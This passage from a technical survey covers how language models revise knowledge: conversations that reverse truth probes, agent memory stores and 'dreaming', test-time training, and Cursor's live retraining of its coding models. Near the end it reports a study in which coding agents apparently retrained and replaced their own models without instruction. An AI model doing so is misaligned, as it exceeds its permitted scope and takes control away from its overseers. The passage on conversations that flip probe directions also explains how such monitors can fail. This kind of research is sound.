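Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is its false answer. If the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 on the sound question, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative total means that the probe, reading the model's activity, scores the false answers higher overall than the factual ones.

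The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, then included two questions with reversed answers. By the end of this exchange, the margin on other questions had turned negative. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same effects with more noise.

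The probe might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is nearly always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to mark factual answers in either case. They used this stricter probe for everything that followed.

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin turned negative on questions about each conversation's topic. After the first conversation, for example, the claim that the model has subjective experiences was on the factual side and the denial was not. The researchers counted the denial as factual, which is open to dispute, but the chakra questions had less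 ambiguous answers. The margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No prior conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
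| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Replaying a script and holding a live conversation had similar effects. When the user instead asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 than in the largest one, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

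The reversed direction may not have caused the wrong answers, since representations often turn out to have no effect on a model's output. Lampinen and colleagues could not test this directly because they read the activity after the answer was already in place. In a related experiment, they changed the activity just before the answer. With no prior conversation, pushing it along a certain direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. The consciousness conversation produced no such reversal. So a conversation can change what a direction does as well as what a probe reads from it, which is a problem for monitors that rely on fixed directions.

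### Role-play or concept shift

These reversals have two possible explanations. The model's distinction between true and false may now apply to different cases, which would be a concept shift. Or the conversation may have led the model to play a character with unusual views, so that its activity reflects what that character would assert.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and several of their results support it. In one script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which a lasting revision would not do. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a model writing a story on request is narrating rather than speaking as the believer, as it does in the chakra conversation. In another test, a user ended that conversation by saying it had been an evaluation and asking the model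 to review its replies. After a single critical reply, the margin had moved much of the way back but was still below zero.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe on false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but neither such prompts nor biographical examples in the context changed the probe's readings much. Still, false statements that the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones that the character would have rejected. Some forms of training that change the weights moved the readings considerably further.

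Both studies found that a model can speak in character without a general change in what it represents as true, but they differ on how much the character changes the model's representation of the character's own claims. The most likely reason is the content of the context. In the chakra conversation, the chatbot repeatedly makes claims about the subject of the later questions, while a biography of Darwin mostly establishes who is speaking. Where the studies read the activity probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results hardly changed when they moved each statement from its usual place in the user's message to the model's reply. The studies also used different models, so the explanation based on context remains a guess.

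On present evidence, role-play explains the reversals better than a lasting concept shift does. The reversals can still cause harm, because a user who asks about chakras at the end of that conversation gets wrong answers under either explanation. Whether long contexts also pull a system away from its assigned objective is a separate question, covered with the measurements of goal drift.

The two explanations predict different behaviour from the coding assistant. Suppose it has read the pandas 3.0 release notes and now writes correct code. If its concept of a copy has shifted for the session, it should also apply the new rule when the programmer asks it to review a colleague's code, explain an error or plan a migration. If it is only continuing a pattern, it may go back to the old rule as soon as the task or the role changes. A programmer can test this without access to the model's internal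 activity by asking it to review code that was correct under the old version.

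## Memory that carries over between sessions

What the coding assistant learns from the pandas release notes lasts only for the session. Many deployed systems keep information longer by saving text to files and reading it later. These systems are usually agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the cycle for agents that run indefinitely. The agent is inactive most of the time. When a message or scheduled task starts a run, the agent opens a session, does the work, and then updates a store of information that should carry over. The next run begins with the same weights and the updated store.

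Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines what such a store contributes and defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude, the company's model, gains from experience and keeps across sessions. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the definition excludes weight changes, in-context learning, and compaction, in which Claude summarises the earlier part of a conversation so that it can continue in a new context window. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026) sets out the four layers that Anthropic distinguishes. The last column applies them to the coding assistant.

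| Layer | What it holds | How a later session uses it | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and results | Searches or rereads them | The log of the day its code failed under pandas 3.0 |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent chose to keep | Opens the relevant file | "This project uses pandas 3.0" |
| Representations, such as a wiki | Linked pages arranged by topic | Follows the links | A page on the project's tables |
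| Injected context | A short text loaded at the start | Has it without searching | An index of the notes |

### Deciding what to write down

When an agent decides what to save, it has to predict what it will need later. Anthropic tested how well Claude does this on Continual Learning Bench, a set of long tasks that reward the use of memory. In one task, Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it receives the correct one and can write a note. Each question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over.

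The notes raised scores considerably. 박정환 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, and that Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so the difference came from the notes in the folder. The scores don't show how deep the revision went, because Opus 5 saved answers to earlier questions alongside general rules, and the effects of the two weren't measured separately.

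According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it, and saving the result as a rule along with the reason for believing it.

Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read the files first and test its explanations. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, which is probably the same result. Detailed rules could hurt the stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to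 record only failures.

### Many notes and few

Anthropic also gave models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for each battle, item and character it met. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, had four badges and ten files. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts Sonnet 3.7's notes at roughly 978,000 characters and Fable 5's at roughly 43,400.

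Fable 5 mostly saved information that the game would not show it again. The player's money and position are on the screen, so a note about them is redundant and soon out of date. But the model would lose its plan for a coming battle unless it wrote the plan down. One file held its current goals, its plans and its own rules for using the folder.

Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 in other ways, so this comparison can't show that fewer notes cause faster progress. There is more direct evidence that the large store hindered Sonnet 3.7. 机器之心 reports that around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

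A short memory store can still contain bad rules. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it on the next try. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. One success is weak evidence for that rule, since the eighth attempt might have worked anyway. In a later session, the agent would read the rule as something it had already established.

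### Getting notes back into the context window

A note has no effect until its text is in the context window. The simplest way to put it there is to load some of the stored notes at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps an index called MEMORY.md and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The index lists what the agent has saved and where, so the agent can open the detailed files when it needs them.

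Text loaded into every session is best kept short, because it takes up space in the context window and any error in it reaches every session. The model also may not follow the text it loads. According to 机器之心, Claude Code's documentation warns that the model follows instruction files less closely as they get longer.

In other systems, the agent itself searches for what it needs. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool for this. The *Memory tool* documentation describes files kept on the developer's own infrastructure, with the developer controlling how they are stored. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the tool, combined with automatic clearing of old material from the context window, improved performance by 39 percent on an internal search test. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

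An agent can fail to load the right note even when its memory store contains it. Lorica describes an agent framework tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles. The framework had saved a rule for every puzzle that came back, but it chose six entries to load before it had seen the task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when one was available.

### Dreaming

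A model can correct some of these problems between sessions by rereading the transcripts, comparing them with the notes, fixing errors, merging duplicates and deciding what belongs in the index. Researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley had earlier proposed using idle time to reorganise a model's context, which they called sleep-time compute. Anthropic calls its version dreaming, and offered it to developers in May 2026 as part of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026).

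Dreaming has an advantage over taking notes during work because the transcript includes what happened next. The clearest example comes from the Pokémon runs, at Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who drops off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came by. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building near the entrance, as its landmark.

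机器之心 traces the error step by step. Claude wrongly wrote down that the Pokémon Center was east of the mountain. When it left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed, and added to its notes that Mt. Moon was done. A few steps later, it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west from the correct side. It used the false note to explain evidence that should have shown the note was wrong.

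Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude found the error by comparing the note with the transcript and corrected it. With the corrected notes, it went back through Mt. Moon and reached the next city. In the run with the original notes, it fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the town before the mountain and never got through. This is a single case, but the two runs started from the same situation and differed in the notes, so it is good evidence that one false entry can block an agent for a long time.

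The correction depended on the transcript containing the truth. Dreaming can catch a note that misreports a session, but if a user gave the agent false information, the transcript contains the same falsehood and the note will appear correct.

Consumer chatbots now use similar methods. In April 2024, OpenAI let ChatGPT users ask it to remember particular facts, and it has since introduced its own form of dreaming. The Decoder reports that the new version raised ChatGPT's scores from 31.4 to 71.3 percent for using personal preferences and from 52.2 to 75.1 percent for freshness. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but according to OpenAI's help pages, the summary may not include everything the system can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and deleting a memory does not delete past chats. Any system that builds its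 notes from old conversations could in principle recreate a deleted note from a conversation that remains.

### When a wiki helps

Dreaming can also produce a whole wiki rather than a list of notes. Anthropic had Opus 5 write one about the internal documents, about 350,000 files, of Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought. Over up to 128 sessions, Opus 5 added pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the documents. Using the wiki alone, Claude met 13 percent of the grading criteria on 25 questions after two sessions of dreaming and 48 percent after 128. It met 53 percent with search alone and 61 percent with search and the wiki together, which also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

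The wiki's advantage over search depends on the question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents, Claude scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search. On another legal task, where a single document often held the answer, 机器之心 reports no clear gain. In one case the wiki was 1.77 times as long as the documents it covered.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues that strong models need no such preparation. In his tests for the company Hatchery, dreaming gave no improvement over letting the agent search its own event logs, and searching worked better as models improved. The two sets of results are compatible if most questions in his benchmarks can be answered from one place in the log. A searching agent summarises only when it knows the question, so it avoids storing a wrong summary. But it has to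 repeat the work for each question, and it can miss patterns visible only across hundreds of sessions.

### Skills and self-edited prompts

Some agents save procedures, called skills, as well as facts. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with code, that the agent loads for a matching task. The coding assistant might save a skill for moving a project to pandas 3.0, with a checklist and a script that finds lines relying on the old behaviour. ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may derive skills from experience. One model extracts memories from finished sessions, and a second merges them, removes duplicates and sometimes turns repeated work into a skill. The model still decides when to use a skill, but any script in the skill runs exactly as written, even if it contains mistakes.

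An agent can also revise its own instructions. In one of Anthropic's legal tasks, several agents building a wiki wrote to a shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote one another's entries. Claude's briefing from this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude examine the failures, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. According to Lorica, the new version covered all 57 facts.

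Two methods from 2025, GEPA and ACE, turn this loop into a general procedure. GEPA runs a prompt on a set of tasks and gives a language model the transcripts and scores. The model diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps any version that does best on at least one task, even if its average score is poor, so later versions can build on a lesson about a rare kind of task.

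ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, maintains a playbook of short entries. One role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third adds or changes individual entries. Models asked to rewrite a long text often shorten it and lose detail, which ACE avoids by editing entries separately. ACE does not change the model's weights.

### How deep a written revision can go

A note can record a revision at any of the three depths. It can record that the project uses pandas 3.0, that every selection now behaves as a copy, or what `pd.col` means. But each time the note enters the context window, the model interprets it with fixed weights, so the limits of in-context learning apply to notes too.

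Written notes are a useful form of context because they can state a pattern that the model would otherwise have to work out. In the hidden-grid experiments, the Gemini models did far better when the prompt described the grid than when they had to infer it. If dreaming finds a regularity across many transcripts and states it in a sentence, later sessions can apply it without having to infer it. A system with fixed weights could accumulate new concepts this way, as long as someone or something can put them into words the model understands. The contract example partly illustrates this, since Claude changed how it divided up the material, but it used familiar categories.

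A concept stored in a note is also available to the assistant only when the note is loaded. If the assistant has filed the new copying rule under "writing code", the system may not load that file when the programmer asks for a review of a colleague's work. The assistant would then fall back on what its weights contain and fail the test for a concept shift because of how the note was filed, even if it understands the rule whenever it reads it.

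### Inherited stores and lasting errors

A store usually outlives the model that wrote it. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the state z includes both the weights, θ, and the store, m. When the developer replaces θ with θ′ and keeps m, the assistant's behaviour changes from

p(· | θ, m, x) to p(· | θ′, m, x)

Tests of the new model with an empty memory store don't measure how it behaves with a full one, and neither do old tests of the previous model with the full store. The user is therefore the first to try the new model with the full store.

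The same text can affect the two models differently. Sonnet 4.6 often did not read its notes, so a false entry might do little harm until developers switch to a successor such as Sonnet 5, which reads the folder nearly every time. Instructions written to help the older model may hold back the newer one. Lorica therefore advises developers to review their memory prompts whenever they change models.

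The successor's training may also be more up to date than the store. For example, the store might contain a note from 2025 with an instruction to make an extra copy of every pandas selection. A model trained after pandas 3.0 has learned that the copy is unnecessary, but the note is in its context window and, as Jeripity Venkata found, will usually override what the model learned in training. An old store can therefore undo part of an upgrade. Outdated notes can even be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31.

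Errors compound when the agent uses one false note to write another, as it did at Mt. Moon. A simple calculation shows what correction has to achieve. Let e be the number of false notes in the store. Suppose that each session adds a new errors from outside and b further errors for every false note already there, and that dreaming then removes a share c of the total. The number after the next session is

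e′ = (1 − c) · [(1 + b)·e + a]

The errors level off only if (1 − c)(1 + b) is less than 1. If every four false notes lead to one more per session, b is 0.25, and dreaming has to remove more than a fifth of all errors each time. If it removes less than a fifth, the number of errors grows faster and faster. These values are illustrative, and real errors differ greatly in how much they spread. Whether a memory store can also pull an agent away from its objective is better discussed with the measurements of goal drift.

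A developer who keeps the transcripts can have the new model read them and write new notes instead of inheriting the old model's conclusions. If only the notes survive, the new model needs another way to tell a tested rule from a guess. Opus 5's habit of recording how it knew a rule was right helps, as does a version number for rules about software. A note such as "Make an extra copy (pandas 2.2, after a test failed)" gives the next model a reason to check whether the advice still applies.

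## Weights that change while the model reads

In test-time training, some of a model's weights change during use, whereas a memory store carries text from one session to the next and leaves the weights fixed. As the model reads a document, it predicts each token, measures its error and adjusts part of the network to reduce it. Researchers call the adjustable part the fast weights and the rest the slow weights, a distinction that dates from the 1980s. If the coding assistant worked this way, reading the pandas release notes would change its weights, and that change could still affect its code after the notes had left its context window.

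### One step of learning

Suppose the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p. Its error, or loss, is ℓ = −ln p, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the loss fastest. The model moves its weights a small distance the opposite way:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

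Here Wₜ₋₁ is the set of weights before the step, ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and η controls the size of the step. Developers use the same kind of step to train models. The step needs no human labels because the document contains the correct answer to every prediction.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) illustrates this with a transformer that has no attention layers, so it can use only the current token. After reading x₁ and x₂, it has to predict x₃ from x₂ alone. With test-time training, it first trains on predicting x₂ from x₁, and that update leaves some information about x₁ in the weights.

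Updating after every token is slow, because the steps can't run in parallel, and a single odd token can throw the weights off. The practical version averages the gradient over a batch of b tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens in batch i. The model predicts all of them with the weights it had at the end of the previous batch.

### A document of 128,000 tokens

In their main experiments, Tandon and colleagues used batches of about 1,000 tokens and an attention window of 8,000 tokens. The window covers the current batch, which the weights do not yet reflect.

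Suppose the coding assistant reads 128,000 tokens, starting with 1,000 tokens of pandas release notes and continuing with a project's code. It reads the notes with its starting weights, W₀, and then makes the first update, which gives W₁. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with W₁, updates again, and continues this way for a total of 128 updates. By token 100,000 it is using W₉₉, and its attention reaches back only to about token 92,000, so the notes can now influence it only through the changes they made to the weights.

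The updates continue while the assistant writes its answer. After every 1,000 tokens it writes, it trains on those too, so it could reinforce its own mistakes. Tandon and colleagues had their models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens and found the text reasonable, but this check was limited, and the models had not been trained as assistants.

### Preparing the starting weights

Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are. Test-time training needs weights that predict well after they have been updated, so the developer adds an outer loop. It treats each training document as if a user had supplied it, performs all the updates, and adds up the losses along the way:

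L(W₀) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the document. The developer then adjusts the starting weights, W₀, to reduce L, which requires calculating how a change in W₀ would alter every later update.

In the model without attention, test-time training barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When they came from the outer loop, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention, which can look back at every earlier token. What a model learns from a document therefore depends heavily on its training before release.

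### What the method gains and loses

The largest models in the study had 3 billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues found a lower loss than with full attention, and the advantage held roughly steady as the context grew. The model also read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. Its work per token stays constant, while with full attention it grows with each new token.

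Most of the advantage in loss came from early tokens and was present before the first update, when the two models performed the same computation with different weights. The lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned more from the document. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the next batch of tokens, because later updates will prepare the model for the rest.

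Comparing the same network with and without updates is a better measure of learning. In a model with 760 million weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, updating reduced the loss from 2.825 to 2.805, raising the probability of the correct token by about 2 percent on average. The benefit is larger in long documents. A network that could look back only 8,000 tokens kept pace with full attention when it updated its weights as it read, but fell well behind without updates.

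A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Tandon and colleagues updated only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, or 6 of 24 in the 760-million-weight model. Updating one or three blocks was not enough to match full attention in long contexts, and updating twelve was hardly better than updating six. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, which is meant to preserve knowledge from training and so limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new material.

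The method is poor at exact recall. In one test, the model had to find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text:

| Length of text | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | Window with test-time training | Share of text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
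| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The scores with test-time training are close to the share of the text that the window covers. Apparently, the model found the passkey only when it was still in the window, and the updated weights did not help. A coding assistant of this kind might learn a project's conventions but be unable to reproduce a function name it read 50,000 tokens earlier.

Training is also slow. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which most training is usually done, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

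### Titans, Hope and query-only updates

Other methods differ in which weights they change and what error they try to reduce. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a separate memory network. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, two vectors that work roughly like an address and its contents. The memory M learns to produce the value v from the key k, with the loss ‖M(k) − v‖². The gradient of this loss is large when the memory predicts the value badly, so they call it surprise. The update has two parts:

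Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The first line combines the surprise from the current token xₜ with some of the surprise from earlier tokens, which helps the memory store what follows an unexpected event. In the second line, αₜ sets how much the memory forgets, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the memory helped when the model had to read its input in pieces. But updating the memory did not produce meaningful learning when the rest of the network was frozen.

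*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture called Hope, in which different MLPs update at different rates. Fast ones adapt to recent text, while slow ones keep information for longer. In one test, models read material on Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated both into English. Ordinary in-context learning did much worse than when it had only one language to learn. Hope with three additional levels of memory nearly matched in-context learning's results on each language alone.

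Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, change only the weights that produce queries, the vectors attention uses to search the context. They aim to fix a problem called score dilution. Attention gives every earlier token a score and divides its weight among them. If m irrelevant tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, the relevant token receives at most

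1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

of the attention. With 1,000 such tokens and Δ = 2, that is about 0.7 percent. The model reads the document once, stores its keys and values, and then practises next-token prediction on random passages while adjusting the queries. This raised the scores of Qwen3-4B by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. The stored document stays the same, and only the model's way of searching it changes.

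### Adapting existing models

In 2026, researchers concentrated on adding test-time training to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last matrix of an existing MLP as the fast weights, so the model needs no new layers and only modest further training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's internal state at the next position as the training target. This improved scores on long-document questions by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on the in-place method and makes the updates depend on the query.

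| Source | What changes | Training signal | A model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Error on the next token | 3 billion weights |
| Behrouz and colleagues, Titans | A separate memory network | Error in producing a value from its key | 760 million |
| Behrouz and colleagues, Hope | MLPs at several speeds | Depends on the task, usually the next token | Llama3-8B |
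| Bansal and colleagues | Query weights | Error on the next token in random passages | Qwen3-4B |
| Feng and colleagues | Last matrix of existing MLPs | Match with a target built from upcoming tokens | Qwen3-4B |

These are research models, and those with 8 billion weights are among the largest. DeltaNet, a simpler related design from 2021, uses a single linear layer as its memory. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tested an extension of it at larger scale in its Kimi Linear model. So whether large models already use test-time training depends partly on whether this kind of memory counts as weights.

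### Deeper revision or another store

A change to the weights sounds more fundamental than a change to the context, but mathematically the two can be equivalent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed this for a single block. Let a be the output of the attention layer without the context, a + δ its output with the context, and W the first matrix of the MLP. The context has the same effect as adding

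ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). If these were single numbers, with W = 2, a = 3 and δ = 1.5, then ΔW would be 1, and both sides would equal 9.

This equivalence holds even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful. The required weight change also differs from token to token, whereas test-time training applies one set of changed weights to everything that follows. Still, the equivalence shows that a revision isn't deeper just because it is in the weights.

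The method of Feng and colleagues is close to attention in a more direct way. For each token i it has read, the model adds ηvᵢzᵢᵀ to the matrix, where zᵢ is the activity inside the MLP and vᵢ carries information about the next token. When a later token produces activity z, the output is

W₀z + η Σᵢ vᵢ(zᵢ·z)

The product zᵢ·z is large when the two activities are similar, so the layer finds earlier tokens that resemble the current one and adds information about what followed them, much as an induction circuit does. Unlike attention, which stores each earlier token separately, this method adds them all into one fixed-size matrix, which saves space but loses detail.

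In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026), Liu, Elflein and colleagues proved a similar result for a broad class of methods that, like Titans, learn to match keys with values. They also retrained a language model with the direction of every update reversed, so that each step made the memory worse at matching keys with values. The model did slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.19 instead of 16.43. The rest of the network had adapted to the reversed updates, which suggests that the memory's usefulness did not depend on storing accurate pairs.

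Hope was 100 percent accurate at judging whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, while a transformer was at most 46 percent accurate. But an older recurrent network (one that carries a running summary from token to token) also scored 100 percent with fixed weights, so this ability does not require test-time training.

Most of these methods are best described as in-context learning with a smaller and less exact store. The end-to-end method is harder to judge because Liu, Elflein and colleagues exclude it from their proof, and its updates adjust several layers together to reduce the model's final error. It might form concepts that attention alone would not, but lower loss on books can't establish this. The hidden-grid experiments could be adapted to test it. A model would read a long walk over the grid until the walk had left its attention window, then answer questions that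 require the layout. If it could apply the layout to a new task, and changing the updated weights removed that ability, it would have gained a new operative concept.

### When the document ends

Developers usually discard the changes and restore the original weights, W₀, before the next document. Behrouz and colleagues regard test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the knowledge disappears with the context. On the scale of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system that resets also belongs with in-context learners, even though its weights change, because nothing carries over between sessions. If the developer keeps the changes, the system moves to the parameter-based level.

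Keeping the weight changes makes sense when one input leads into the next. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot's control network adapted to video from its workstation and improved much more when it kept its changes instead of resetting. Inputs from a programmer who works on the same project every day are similarly connected.

But the outer loop trains W₀ as a starting point for only one document at a time. It does not train the model to begin a second document from W₁₂₈, so a developer who wants to keep the changes would have to train and test the model on long sequences of documents. Saving the changed weights would also take far more storage than saving the text. In the 760-million-weight model, about 88 million weights change, which would take up roughly 176 megabytes per user at two bytes each. The text of a 128,000-token document takes up about half a megabyte.

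Some architectures can discard only part of what they have learned. In Titans, the forgetting rate αₜ determines whether the memory clears gradually or all at once. At a constant rate of 0.01, half of what the memory holds would remain after 69 updates and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. In one version of Hope, a fast block resets when its context ends, but a slower block supplies its new starting state, so some of what the system has learned can carry over.

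A developer who keeps the changes could store separate weights for each user, which would confine a bad update to one account, or merge updates from many users into a shared model, which would amount to retraining it on live use. For the coding assistant, it may be simplest to reset the weights after each session and save a written note about pandas 3.0 that the programmer can read and correct.

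## Retraining on live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has retrained its own models on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can release a new checkpoint of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, as often as every five hours. The process uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Cursor first used this method on Tab, a simpler model.

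### Learning when to make a suggestion

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

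0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so training pushes Tab to show a suggestion only when its chances are better than that.

To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ r · ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

Here J is the average reward, θ is the set of weights, s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab did, r is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that Tab would do a in state s. Training makes Tab more likely to repeat an accepted suggestion in the same situation and less likely to repeat a rejected one, though a rejection moves the weights only a third as strongly.

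The formula holds only if the actions came from the current weights. After each update, the existing data come from the old weights, so Cursor has to release the new model and collect new user reactions. Training on data from the current model is called on-policy. For Tab, releasing a model and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new model would make 79, and if the 28 percent is a relative increase, users would again accept about 30. Almost all of the increase in acceptance rate would then come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

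### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Live training avoids this problem by using real users.

Each cycle starts when software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts them into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

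Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, but they were measured on real work. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many training cycles produced the gains, so it is hard to tell from these figures how fast improvements add up.

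Such a revision reaches everyone who uses the model and lasts until later training overwrites it or Cursor returns to an earlier checkpoint. The company was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would limit the reach of some revisions. Cursor later released Composer 2.5, based on the open model Kimi K2.5. By November 2026, the company's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models instead of Composer, and it is unclear whether live retraining continues.

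People set up and ran the training at Cursor, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which coding agents doing routine maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced their own models without being instructed to.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

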